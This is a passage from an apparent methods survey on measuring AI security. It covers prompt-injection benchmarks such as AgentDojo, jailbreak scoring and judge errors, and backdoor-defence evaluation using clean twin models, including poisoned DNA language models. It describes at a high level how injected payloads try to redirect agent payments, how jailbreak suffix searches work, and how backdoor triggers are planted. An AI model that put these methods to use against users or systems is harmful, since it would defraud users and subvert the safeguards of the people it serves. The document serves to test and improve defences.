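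The two figures, however, come from runs with different attacks. The old harness mostly repeated one crude payload, while the new one delivered 43 subtler ones, many requiring several steps. A small model may follow a blunt instruction but fail to follow a complicated one, so some of the original successes could have been real. Rerunning the crude payload under the corrected scorer would have helped to show whether they were, but Shaw does not report such a test. Zero successes in 43 trials is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 8%. Shaw claims only that the reported vulnerability does not appear under a valid harness, and warns against reading the zero as proof of safety.

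The study also covers only one benchmark, one domain with five tools, and fixed attacks that were not adapted to the defences. Shaw is withholding the full attack suites and the per-scenario results until final publication, so outsiders cannot yet re-score the runs. The paper does not show how common these defects are.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) describes similar faults in Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool controlled by the attacker. The agent chooses a set of tools to run at each step of a task, but the harness was adding the attacker's tool to that set. When GPT-4o could choose freely from a list that still contained the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The benchmark's utility score was also unreliable, because some models got full marks by calling every available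 tool at every step, whether or not they had done the task.

### Scorers that are too strict

These faults mostly made agents look more vulnerable than they were. Scorers can also make agents look safer than they are by missing attacks that largely worked. AgentDojo's check requires the exact outcome the attacker wanted, so a transfer to a slightly wrong account number counts as a failed attack.

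*Render Before Reading* tests a defence that turns untrusted text into a picture before the model sees it. Models read such pictures well but sometimes garble long numbers, so an attack could be counted as a failure only because the model miscopied an argument. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly copied 92.7% of the words containing digits, email addresses or links from pictures, compared with 100% from text. The paper therefore scores the same runs a second time and also counts attempts with wrong or incomplete arguments.

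| Model | Text, exact outcome | Text, attempts included | Picture, exact outcome | Picture, attempts included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 32.3% | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.1% | 86.2% | 41.5% | 47.7% |

The defence still lowers the ASR considerably, though by slightly less than under the exact check. Misread digits may account for some of the difference, but the paper does not establish this. The exact check is better for measuring whether the attacker profits, but it misses misdirected payments, where the agent has still obeyed the attacker and the user has still lost the money.

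Papers that use the same benchmark may also score it differently. *SecInfer* (2025) counts an AgentDojo attack as successful if the agent calls the attacker's tool, while the benchmark itself checks the outcome. *Render Before Reading* tries seven attack templates on each pairing and counts the pairing as compromised if any of them works, which gives a higher figure than the average over templates. Readers can't compare such rates without knowing how each was scored.

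### Agents that do nothing

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten of Shaw's simple tool tasks because it wrote free text where the harness expected a tool call. An agent that makes no tool calls cannot send money to anyone, including an attacker. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable, which is right because recording zero successful attacks would rank it above every working model.

Capable models can also record zero successful attacks because they stop to ask for clarification, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in *Render Before Reading* until the researchers told it to act without asking. With that prompt and no defence, the seven fixed templates compromised 1.5% of the pairings, and a pool of attacks from automated search and paid human testers compromised 97.6% of the banking pairings. The original zero was therefore weak evidence of the model's security, though the stronger attacks probably account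 for most of the rise and the comparison doesn't show how much the hesitation had contributed. In real use, stopping to ask may be a sensible response to a suspicious bill, but the benchmark should record it as a question to the user and show how much it reduces utility.

In some runs, the agent never encounters the attack. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, ran four agents on AgentDojo tasks and recorded whether the injected text appeared in any tool output the model received, separately from whether the attack succeeded. If the text appears in only 40 of 100 attack runs, for example, the attack success rate over all 100 cannot exceed 40%, even if the agent obeys every injection it sees.

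One remedy is to calculate the ASR only over tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Let Uᵢ be 1 if it completes task i without an attack and 0 otherwise, and let aᵢ be 1 if at least one attack on that task succeeds. Then

conditioned ASR = Σ Uᵢaᵢ / Σ Uᵢ

Suppose an agent can do 20 out of 100 tasks, and attacks succeed on 10 of those 20 and on none of the others. The ordinary ASR is 10%, but the conditioned ASR is 50%. If the agent can do none of the tasks, the conditioned ASR is undefined, which is less misleading than zero. The drawback of conditioning is a smaller sample of easier tasks. *SecInfer* similarly excludes whole suites. It tests Qwen3-8B only on the Slack suite because the model did poorly on the others, so its AgentDojo result covers one of four domains.

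Shahriyar and colleagues also report joint completion, the share of tasks that the agent finishes without harm in every valid version, attacked or not. An agent that does nothing scores zero on this measure, unless some tasks count as complete without any action. The researchers also checked AgentDojo for such tasks.

### When the injection destroys the task

A defence can also score worse because of damage done by the benchmark. In several AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaces information that the user's task needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues give the example of a bill whose items and amounts disappear when the harness inserts the attack. The agent can't pay this bill, whether or not it obeys the attacker. Even a guardrail that identified the attacker's words exactly could only delete them, leaving an empty bill.

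Ma and colleagues print a trace of this happening. The filter PIGuard removed nearly all of the injected text from a December bill, which left the agent nothing to pay. The ASR correctly counted the attack as failed. But a table of utility under attack would count the lost payment against PIGuard, even though the bill had lost its contents before it reached the filter. PIGuard does reduce utility in runs without any injection.

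Some of AgentDojo's utility checks are too rigid. In one task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, and the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. An agent that sends the correct summary and then a second message fails.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the injections so that they no longer erased needed information, and rewrote the checks to test content. These changes raised undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, so at least 11 percentage points of the apparent damage from attacks had come from the benchmark. They report the two repairs together, so the share due to each is unknown. They were also testing their own defence, but this comparison involves no defence, so it gives their method no direct advantage.

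### Automated judges of harmful answers

With chatbots, the attacker is often the user, who tries to get a forbidden answer out of the model, which is called jailbreaking. A successful jailbreak doesn't change anything the harness can check directly, such as a bank balance, so most harnesses use another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful.

Errors in the attack code can also distort the count. Some jailbreaks search for a string of characters that makes the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that mishandling a single space at the start of that phrase could reduce the measured attack success rate by 28%. The space usually disappears when the software converts the model's output back into readable text, so a person checking the answers would not see the error. They also found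 popular attack code that let the search use control symbols no real user could type, so the harness counts attacks that are impossible in practice.

Judges then add their own errors. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on about 5.3 million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% across models derived from the same original. A ranking of defences could therefore change with the choice of judge.

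*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with people. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, kept the answers that one judge had marked as harmful, and collected human ratings for 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified harmful requests, one of these judges was right only 45% of the time. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

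The title overstates the result somewhat. One judge had already marked every rated answer as a successful attack, so the sample contains few of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The study still gives good evidence that judges raise many false alarms under attack. It cannot show how many successful attacks they miss, because nobody rated the answers that the first judge had passed as safe.

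False alarms matter most for attacks that try many times and count one flagged answer as a success. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a judge wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless answers, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of being counted as a success even when every answer is harmless. In one study's highlighted example, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest attack success rate. It had the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

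Beyer and colleagues recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. If half of 100 flagged answers turn out to be harmless, the standard error of that estimate is five percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a bad judge. The person checking should also look at some unflagged answers, because any attacks the judge missed will be among them.

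### Empty answers, cut-off answers and service errors

Some trials produce no usable answer. In an audio test in *Render Before Reading*, the company hosting one model rejected all 56 trials that used a particular attack template, so they never reached the model. The paper marks the affected figures and says that such rejections must not be confused with refusals by the model. The reported attack success rate for text input was 50.5%, or 198 of 392 trials. Leaving out the rejected trials gives 58.9%. If all 56 had succeeded, the rate would have been 64.8%.

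For any run with S successes and E trials lost to errors out of N, a harness can report that the attack success rate (ASR) lies between S/N and (S + E)/N. If this range is wide, the lost trials could change the conclusion and should be rerun. If the host's filter is part of the system under test, though, a rejection counts as a block rather than a lost trial, and the results should credit the filter, not the model.

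Sometimes the defence causes the error. When the picture defence turned each long tool output into one tall image, the service rejected many of the images for their size, and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 90% when it received text. Splitting the same content into pages raised the completion rate to 99%. The 14% reflects a real flaw in the first design, but it doesn't measure whether the model can work from pictures.

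An agent can call a tool without writing anything to the user, so the harness should check for tool calls before it records an empty answer as no action. In one test, Kimi K2.6 returned no visible text in 78 of the 392 trials with text input, and the service logged no error. If an empty answer comes with no tool calls, the harness should count the trial in a separate category, because the model has neither refused the attacker nor helped the user.

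Cut-off answers can distort the measured rates of both attack success and task completion. A harmful answer may look harmless if the harness stops it after the opening lines, and an agent that reaches the length limit may finish neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Beyer and colleagues recommend letting the model finish its reply and judging all of it. Runs being compared should at least have the same limit. *SecOPD* used a limit of 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for its defended model and 16,384 for the undefended one, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

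The same paper shows why people should read a sample of the failures. Its researchers examined 46 maths problems that the undefended model solved and the defended one apparently got wrong. In 12 cases the defended model's answer was correct, but the scorer failed to extract it or rejected its format. Ten answers were incomplete, and 20 ended with a solution to an unrelated problem, which is real damage from the defence. Only four contained a mistake in reasoning.

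### Checks before the run starts

Many of these faults are visible in the scenario files before any model runs. Shaw's harness does not start if a scenario fails any of four checks.

- The payload's location exists. Each scenario gives an exact address, such as a file path or a database column, and the harness stops if it cannot find it.
- The user's task reads that location. An injection in a file that the task never needs will fail against any agent.
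- The attacker's goal can register as a success. If the success condition names a tool or column that doesn't exist, the ASR will be zero whatever the agent does.
- The agent can complete the ordinary task with the files, data and tools provided.

These checks would have stopped the audited benchmark at its first undelivered payload. They might not catch AgentDojo's empty bill, because the file exists, the agent reads it and the payment tool works. Shahriyar and colleagues address this with a "task contract", a list of the facts that define a task, such as the payee and the amount. The harness rejects any scenario in which the attack has changed those facts. In AgentDojo's Slack suite, for example, one injection point is also a channel name, so writing an attack there changes which channel the task refers to.

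Replaying a stored solution is a common and useful way to test whether a task is still possible, but it can mislead. Shahriyar and colleagues built 96 small test cases in which they could search every route to the goal. The stored solution failed in 32 cases where another approved route still worked, and it succeeded in 16 where the task had changed. A failed replay is therefore a reason to examine the scenario, but not enough to discard it.

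An agent may also fail to open a file that its task requires. Although all 43 of Shaw's scenarios had passed the checks, Llama 3.1 8B never opened the injected material in two of them. The trace has to record whether the model received the payload, so that these two trials don't count as attacks it resisted.

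## Clean reference runs

Even when a harness counts attacks correctly, its results can be misleading about how much a defence lowers accuracy. Papers on backdoor defences usually report the poisoned model's clean accuracy before and after the defence, and attribute the drop to removing the backdoor. But the same defence might also have lowered the accuracy of an unpoisoned model. And if the poisoned model was badly trained, the defence might even raise its accuracy, so that removing the backdoor seems to cause no loss. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to run the defence on a clean model as well.

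### Four runs

A poisoned model and a clean one, each with and without the defence, make four runs.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | Whether the attack works, and the accuracy the model starts from | Whether the attack still works, and the accuracy that is left |
| Clean model | The accuracy the recipe gives without poison, and how often the scorer counts a success by chance | What the defence does to a model with nothing to remove |

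Most papers report the two poisoned runs, and some add the undefended clean model to show what the poisoning itself cost. The defended clean model is usually missing. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, and listed behaviour under benign conditions among the things that papers report too little. They ran defences on unpoisoned models themselves, though according to Xu and colleagues they gave only the final accuracies and did not subtract them from anything. Xu and colleagues also read the six papers behind the defences and the rating that they studied. None of the six had run its defence on a clean model. (An oracle defence can add a fifth run to these four.)

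### What counts as a clean model

The easiest reference to obtain is a published clean score, such as the accuracy that another paper reports for the same architecture. Comparing a poisoned model's score with it can show that the model is suspiciously weak. But running a defence requires the clean model itself, and the published score may come from longer training or different settings.

Researchers can run the defence on a clean model trained independently with the same architecture and recipe as the poisoned model but a different seed. Its accuracy will differ from the poisoned model's partly because of the poison and partly because any two training runs differ, so a single clean model is weak evidence about a difference of half a percentage point.

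A clean twin is trained with the same recipe, schedule and seed as the poisoned model, but with each poisoned example restored to its original form. The two models can't be matched by seed alone, because the poison changes the course of training. Xu and colleagues found that pairing models by seed did not narrow their intervals, and they needed repeated runs, with up to eleven seeds per attack. The main advantage of a twin is that it shares any mistakes in the poisoned model's recipe.

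### Splitting the reported cost

Xu and colleagues named their method TARE after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents. Write Q for clean accuracy, P for the poisoned model, T for its clean twin, and D(P) and D(T) for the same models after the defence. Then

reported cost = Q(P) − Q(D(P))

tare = Q(T) − Q(D(T))

The tare is the accuracy that the defence costs the clean twin. Adding it to the reported cost and subtracting it again changes nothing, so

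reported cost = tare + { [Q(P) − Q(D(P))] − [Q(T) − Q(D(T))] }

The part in braces is how much poisoning adds to the drop in Q caused by the defence. This split is exact when the baseline is the undefended poisoned model. If a paper measures the drop from another baseline B, such as a published clean score, the reported drop also includes Q(B) − Q(P), a difference that existed before the defence ran.

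The next table shows the split for the BadNets attack in BackdoorBench, on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. The figures are percentage points of clean accuracy, averaged over eleven seeds. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the network. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and uses it to teach the original. SAU and I-BAU train the network to unlearn perturbations like those that trigger a backdoor.

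| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | +0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | +1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The poisoned models lost 1.01 points from fine-tuning, while their clean counterparts lost 0.13. The difference of 0.88 points (95% interval 0.68 to 1.08) means that almost all of the reported loss depended on the model having been poisoned.

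For SAU the equation is 1.39 = 2.70 − 1.31. The last term is negative because the defence reduced the poisoned models' accuracy less than their twins', which started higher and had more to lose. The poisoned models fell from about 91.6% to about 90.3%, and the twins fell from about 93.7% to about 91.0%. This narrowed the twins' lead from 2.06 points to 0.76.

That final gap is another reasonable measure of what poisoning adds. It equals the term in braces plus the starting gap. For SAU this is −1.31 + 2.06, or 0.76 when computed from unrounded values, so the two measures can have opposite signs for the same runs. Averaged over seven defences, poisoning added 0.36 points by the first measure, with an interval that includes zero, and 2.42 points by the second. Xu and colleagues print both measures beside the reported figure and do not correct it.

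The tare is also of practical use to someone who has downloaded a model and does not know whether it has a backdoor. If the chance of a backdoor is p, the expected cost of a defence is

(1 − p) × tare + p × reported cost

Fine-pruning has a better reported performance change than fine-tuning because it slightly improved the poisoned models, but it lowered the clean twins' performance by about a point. Based on the averages in the table, fine-tuning has the smaller expected drop whenever p is below about 43%.

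Some defences behave differently on a clean model. ABL looks for the training examples that the network fits most easily, treats them as poison and makes the network unlearn them. A clean twin has no poison, so ABL made it unlearn ordinary pictures, and it lost 33 points. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of the defence and leave it out of their averages. Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if its detector finds a likely trigger. In a separate set of tests, the detector found none in ten of fourteen clean twins, so those ten went unrepaired and lost nothing. When the researchers forced the repair on clean twins, the twins lost 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 for poisoned models. The average loss for clean models was low because most of them were not repaired, not because the repair did little damage.

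The drop in score from a defence also depends on how much trusted data the defender has. On models with no backdoor, fine-pruning lowered the score by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 when the defender had all of it. Two papers that allow the defender different amounts of data can therefore report different drops for the same defence, even if removing the backdoor does not itself lower the score.

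### The schedule that never decayed

In BackdoorBench, some defences appeared to improve the models they repaired. The cause was a setting in the attacks' training files.

The learning rate sets the size of the steps in which a network learns, and it usually shrinks during training so that the network can settle. By default, BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and lowers the learning rate smoothly along a cosine curve. Three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, use a different schedule that divides the rate by ten at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training stops at epoch 100, so none of these cuts takes effect. The original code for these attacks trained for 600 to 1,000 epochs, which was long enough to reach every cut, but BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the cuts earlier.

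The resulting models had low clean accuracy. In 30 of the public leaderboard's 31 CIFAR settings with a poisoning rate of 5% or less, these three attacks had the three lowest clean accuracies. They averaged 2.1 points below the other attacks on CIFAR-10 with the benchmark's usual network, and 6.3 points below on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning brings a model trained without learning-rate decay up to an accuracy that depends mostly on the fine-tuning itself. WaNet's clean reference models started at 91.5% and finished near 93.5%, while BadNets' started at 93.7% and finished near 93.6%. Fine-tuning as a defence therefore seemed to raise accuracy by two points for WaNet and lower it by a tenth of a point for BadNets. Fine-tuning does more than supply the missing decay, because about three quarters of the rise in WaNet's clean models came before the learning rate began to fall.

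The 2022 BackdoorBench paper lists the number of training epochs for WaNet and Input-Aware. In these attacks the attacker controls the training, so a real attacker could hand over an undertrained model. A defender who fine-tuned that model would gain accuracy, but the gain would come from more training and would not measure how much removing a backdoor reduces accuracy.

### Swapping the schedules

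WaNet and BadNets also differ in their triggers and training methods, so the contrast between them does not prove that the schedule is responsible. Xu and colleagues tested the schedule's effect with a two-by-two experiment. They trained WaNet with the cosine schedule and BadNets with the one that never decays, and changed nothing else. They then ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on the clean twins. The table gives the average tare for the three defences over eleven seeds, with 95% intervals. A negative tare means that the clean twin gained accuracy.

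| Attack | Schedule | Twin's accuracy before defence | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never decays (as supplied) | 91.50% | −1.84 [−2.18, −1.50] |
| WaNet | Cosine (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.78 [+0.70, +0.87] |
| BadNets | Cosine (as supplied) | 93.71% | +0.50 [+0.42, +0.59] |
| BadNets | Never decays (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.08 [−2.40, −1.76] |

The sign of the tare followed the schedule, whichever attack the schedule belonged to. This held for all 44 combinations of attack, schedule and seed when averaged over the three defences, and for 131 of the 132 separate results. The exception was fine-tuning on a BadNets twin, with a tare of −0.03. Before running the swapped schedules, the researchers recorded the expected signs in dated files that they host themselves. They planned five seeds for each swapped schedule and later registered six more.

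On the poisoned WaNet models, the three defences had appeared to improve accuracy by 3.07 points. With the corrected cosine schedule, the improvement fell to 0.25 points with an interval that includes zero, so the defences no longer clearly helped or harmed the model. The attack also became more reliable, producing a working backdoor in all eleven seeds, compared with eight under the supplied schedule. In the three failed seeds, the attack succeeded only 37% to 75% of the time before any defence, although clean accuracy was normal. A researcher who trained only one model might have tested a defence on one of these failed seeds.

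The researchers ran a further test with BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit with its own code. Its WaNet example trains for 200 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 150 and 180. When they stopped training at 100 epochs without moving these cuts, the learning rate never dropped. The clean twin reached only 82.8% accuracy, and fine-tuning raised it by 6.1 points. When they moved the cuts to epochs 50 and 75, the twin reached 91.4% and fine-tuning made almost no difference. Pruning without retraining lowered accuracy under both schedules, as expected if the apparent gains come from extra training.

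Xu and colleagues recorded all four predictions for the lower poisoning rates as failed. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attacks mostly failed to plant a backdoor, though the results at 5% were in the expected direction. I-BAU and fine-pruning do not bring every model to the same accuracy, so starting accuracy explains only part of the accuracy lost with these defenses.

### From the rating to other papers

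BackdoorBench's defence effectiveness rate made the problem harder to notice. Its formula uses max(0, drop in clean accuracy), which counts every gain as zero. A defence that lowers the attack success rate by 95 points scores 0.975 whether clean accuracy stays the same or rises by three points. Xu and colleagues calculated the rate from the leaderboard's figures for five defences and found that the formula had hidden a gain in 13 of 15 results for the three undertrained attacks and in none of 25 results for five attacks with well-trained models. If the published table had shown the gains, someone might have looked at the training files.

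The effect on later papers was small. Of 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench, 48 propose a defence against backdoors already in a model, and one member of the team read all 48. Two of them rely on the undertrained models to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy. The paper on TSBD, a 2024 defence, compares its average accuracy of 91.70% with 91.34% for the undefended models. The paper on CGD, a 2025 defence, reports a 3.4% improvement on WaNet.

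When both defences were rerun on WaNet's clean twins, which have no backdoor to remove, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD by 2.43 with the supplied schedule. With the cosine schedule, TSBD lowered accuracy by 2.59 points and CGD by 0.41. None of the 48 papers mentions that the three attacks produce undertrained models. The claims in question amount to about a sentence per method, and these results do not suggest that either defence fails to remove backdoors.

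### What the tare leaves open

Correcting for a low starting accuracy hardly changes how defences rank. All defences tested against one attack start from the same poisoned model, so a low starting accuracy shifts the reported drop in accuracy equally for each. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the rating with a BadNets clean twin as the reference, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed order. When they retrained WaNet with the cosine schedule, three pairs did, but none of the three had shown a consistent difference across seeds under the original schedule. The low starting accuracy does matter for claims that a defence is better than no defence, and for averages or comparisons across attacks.

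The four runs also can't show how much of the cost is due to removing the backdoor. The term in braces doesn't isolate that share, because a poisoned model also starts from a lower accuracy, which can itself affect the cost. To find out how, the researchers made clean models that were less accurate than their twins for reasons other than poisoning. These models had no backdoor, so any difference from the twin in the cost of a defence had to come from the lower starting accuracy.

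Some of the models were deliberately made worse by giving a few training pictures wrong labels. These models started 1.21 points behind their twins but lost 0.65 points less to the defences. Others were made worse by training them on less data. These started 1.12 points behind their twins and lost about 0.25 points more, though the interval includes zero. Defences can apparently repair the damage from wrong labels better than they can make up for missing data.

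The poisoned models in BackdoorBench started 2.06 points behind. If we extrapolate to a gap of that size, removal would account for 64% of the average reported drop under the first kind of damage and −3% under the second, compared with 15% without any adjustment. The extrapolation is rough because it rests on two points for each kind of damage and on a different set of models, but it shows that a single corrected figure for removal would depend on an untested assumption. The tare does not need that assumption because it comes from the clean twin alone.

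### Attack success on a clean model

A clean model has no backdoor, but it will still give the attacker's label to some triggered pictures by mistake. A ten-class network that is right 93.7% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, will give the attacker's label to about 0.7% of the pictures from other classes. Xu and colleagues measured 0.77% for the BadNets trigger on a model that had not been trained on it. For the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image, the figure was 2.6%, presumably because that trigger makes pictures harder to recognise.

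These rates are the baseline for judging a defence. A defence that leaves BadNets at 0.8% has brought it down to the level of a clean model, and there is no reason to expect zero. A rate well below the baseline might even be a bad sign, because the defence may have trained the network to avoid the target label even for pictures where that label is correct.

The floor also helps researchers decide whether a twin is clean enough to use. BackdoorBench will not run an attack with no poison at all, so most of the twins in TARE contain ten poisoned pictures out of 50,000. Xu and colleagues accept a twin only if the attack succeeds against it less than 5% of the time. With ten poisoned pictures, the success rate was 0.86% for BadNets and 1.18% for WaNet, but 13.4% for Blended, where ten pictures were enough to plant part of a backdoor. Three pictures still gave 5.8% for Blended, so the researchers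 used twins with a single poisoned picture, which scored 2.4% on the first seed. No twin for Input-Aware passed, so TARE reports no tare for that attack.

A partly poisoned twin would bias the comparison by making the clean model resemble the poisoned one. I-BAU's measured tare was 4.35 points with the ten-picture Blended twins and 5.46 with the admissible ones. As a further check, the researchers disabled the benchmark's rule and trained 15 twins with no poison. For the three defences they ran on these twins, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points.

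Attack success on a clean model is mostly noise, so it should not be used to choose a defence's settings. BackdoorBench's version of ANP, a pruning defence, tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate on the test set. On a clean twin, this picks a threshold more or less at random and often prunes very little. When the threshold was instead set to prune as much as an accuracy limit allowed, regardless of attack success, ANP's tare on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

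### Matched training of DNA models

A clean reference can also show that an attack never worked. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, poisoned two kinds of model that read and write DNA sequences. Each poisoned training sample contained a short trigger sequence followed by a fixed payload, which the model was supposed to write whenever the trigger appeared.

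They closely matched the clean and poisoned runs by using the same seed for the initial weights and data order in every run of a given kind of model. A separate seed determined which training slots would receive poison. Outside those slots, the clean and poisoned runs used identical samples at every step. For GENERator, the larger model, they also removed natural occurrences of the triggers from the training data in both the clean and poisoned runs, so the filtering could not cause a difference between them.

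In GENERator, a trigger based on the TATA box, a common DNA motif, failed. The clean model gave the first piece of the payload a probability of about 0.14% after this trigger, and the poisoned model gave it 0.21%. For a trigger based on another motif, the probability rose from about 0.05% in the clean model to 99.9% in the poisoned one. GENERator reads DNA in pieces of six letters, and the last piece of the TATA trigger is the third most common in the training data. That piece appeared about 31 million times in ordinary DNA and only about 27,000 times before the payload, so the payload never became a likely continuation.

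The undefended poisoned run already shows that the attack failed, since the payload hardly ever appeared. The clean run shows that the small remaining probability is what ordinary DNA would produce. It also shows that the successful backdoors did little harm to predictions on sequences without a trigger. Each kind of model had only one training seed, so the results do not show how much these figures would vary between seeds. The study included no defence, so it covers only two of the four runs.

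### Average accuracy and individual classes

Clean accuracy is an average, so a defence can leave it unchanged while lowering accuracy on particular classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after repair. In one example on CIFAR-100, a defence called D3 cut the attack success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points over three repetitions.

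The arithmetic is simple. If class c makes up a share w_c of the test pictures and its accuracy changes by R_c, then

change in overall accuracy = Σ w_c R_c

With 100 equal classes, a loss of 25 points in one class lowers the average by 0.25 points. If another class gains 25 points, the average does not change. Song and colleagues therefore propose reporting the loss in the worst class and a summary of the largest losses, alongside the overall figure. They found that the damage extended beyond the attacker's target class and that the affected classes varied.

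Like the drop in accuracy that is usually reported, these losses are measured only against the poisoned model before repair. This is a weakness because fine-tuning a clean model can also help some classes and hurt others. CIFAR-100 has just 100 test pictures per class, so a class with 70% accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the worst of 100 classes will look bad partly by chance. A loss of 24 points or more in every repetition is too large to dismiss as chance. Researchers could run the same repair on a clean twin and compare the losses class by class to learn how much of the loss is due to the backdoor.

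### When a twin is too expensive

A clean twin requires training a second model for every attack and seed. It also requires knowing which examples the attacker changed. Benchmark designers know this, but a company with a suspicious model does not. Xu and colleagues put the GPU time for their main table, which covers seven attacks and eight defences, at 118 hours. Running this many experiments is practical for a benchmark of small image classifiers but would not be for large models.

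Their cheaper method, TARE-Z, replaces the twin with an independently trained clean model S that has the same architecture and recipe. It estimates the final gap between clean and poisoned models after the defence. The estimate is Q(D(S)) − Q(D(P)), where a twin would have given Q(D(T)) − Q(D(P)). Subtracting one from the other leaves

error = Q(D(S)) − Q(D(T))

The poisoned model cancels out of the error, leaving only the difference between two clean models after the same defence. The error should therefore average zero over many seeds. In a test with eight defence settings and four sets of models, the average error was −0.02 points, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.12.

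A single use of a clean reference run is less accurate. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU on BackdoorBench, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to detect the false gain of about two points on WaNet but too large to measure fine-tuning's tare of 0.13 on BadNets. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the typical error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, because the results of these defences vary considerably between clean models. Xu and colleagues suggest running the defence on two or three clean models first. If the results differ by more than the effect in question, the comparison needs more seeds.

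The recipe has to match as well. When the researchers used a clean Llama model with 3 billion parameters in place of a clean Qwen model with 7 billion, they overestimated the accuracy lost to the defence in all five settings, by 1.3 points on average. A substitute trained with a proper schedule would also be a poor match for one of BackdoorBench's undertrained models, because it would start at a higher accuracy and the defence could improve it less.

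## Oracle defences and why they should match the clean model

A clean model also provides the expected result for a test of the harness. An oracle defence is given the true answer, such as the list of poisoned training images, so it can undo the attack without guesswork. The resulting model should therefore perform like the clean one. If it is less accurate or still responds to the trigger, the harness probably has a fault.

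Only a benchmark can supply a list of the poisoned examples, because its harness created them, so an oracle defence is a check, not a deployable defence.

The word "oracle" has other meanings in related work. Software testers use "test oracle" for the scorer, which judges a trial without affecting the attack. A reference solution, such as AgentDojo's stored tool calls for each task, shows that a task is possible and helps to test the scorer. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses "oracle" for a network that learns to recognise poisoned pictures. It first treats the half of the training set with the lowest loss as poisoned, then improves this split over several rounds. This defence is deployable because the network learns without being given labels for which pictures are poisoned.

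### Restoring and removing the poison

A restoring oracle puts back the original picture and label of every poisoned example, which makes the training set identical to the clean one. With the same seed and deterministic computation, training should then reproduce the clean run's weights exactly. The result should be the clean twin described in the previous section, which the tester can check by comparing hashes of the two model files. Any difference indicates a fault or randomness that the seed does not control. One common cause is a harness that uses a single random generator both to choose the poisoned pictures and to shuffle the data, because the poisoning step uses up random numbers and changes every later shuffle. Koilakos and colleagues avoided this in their DNA models by giving the poisoning step its own seed.

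A removing oracle deletes the poisoned examples. If it deletes 2,500 of 50,000 pictures, each pass through the remaining 47,500 takes 372 weight updates instead of 391 at a batch size of 128, and the same seed shuffles the shorter list into a different order. The resulting model should therefore match the model trained on the full clean dataset only within a tolerance, and it may be slightly worse because it has less training data.

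A better reference for the removing oracle is a clean model trained on the clean data without the examples at the same 2,500 positions. The two training sets are then identical, so the expected difference between the models is zero. The gap between this reduced clean model and the full clean model separately measures the effect of the missing data.

Deleting the poisoned examples sometimes gives the same training set as restoring the originals. Gu and colleagues added their poisoned stop signs as extra copies, so deleting the copies leaves the original set intact.

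An oracle also gives an upper bound for defences that find and filter out poison, because no filter can do better than a perfect list of the poisoned samples. But a defence that adds training can end up more accurate than an oracle that follows the original training recipe, as BackdoorBench's undertrained WaNet twins showed.

### Calculating a tolerance

Even with identical training sets, the removing oracle and its reference may process the pictures in a different order or run on nondeterministic hardware. The tester then has to decide how closely their results must match. Suppose 2,500 of 50,000 training pictures are poisoned. The tester trains five models with the oracle and five clean models on the reduced set, each from its own seed. In both groups, clean accuracy has a standard deviation s of 0.2 percentage points across seeds.

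The mean of n runs has variance s²/n, and the variances of two independent means add up. The standard error of the difference between the means is therefore

SE = √(s²/n + s²/n) = 0.2 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.13 points

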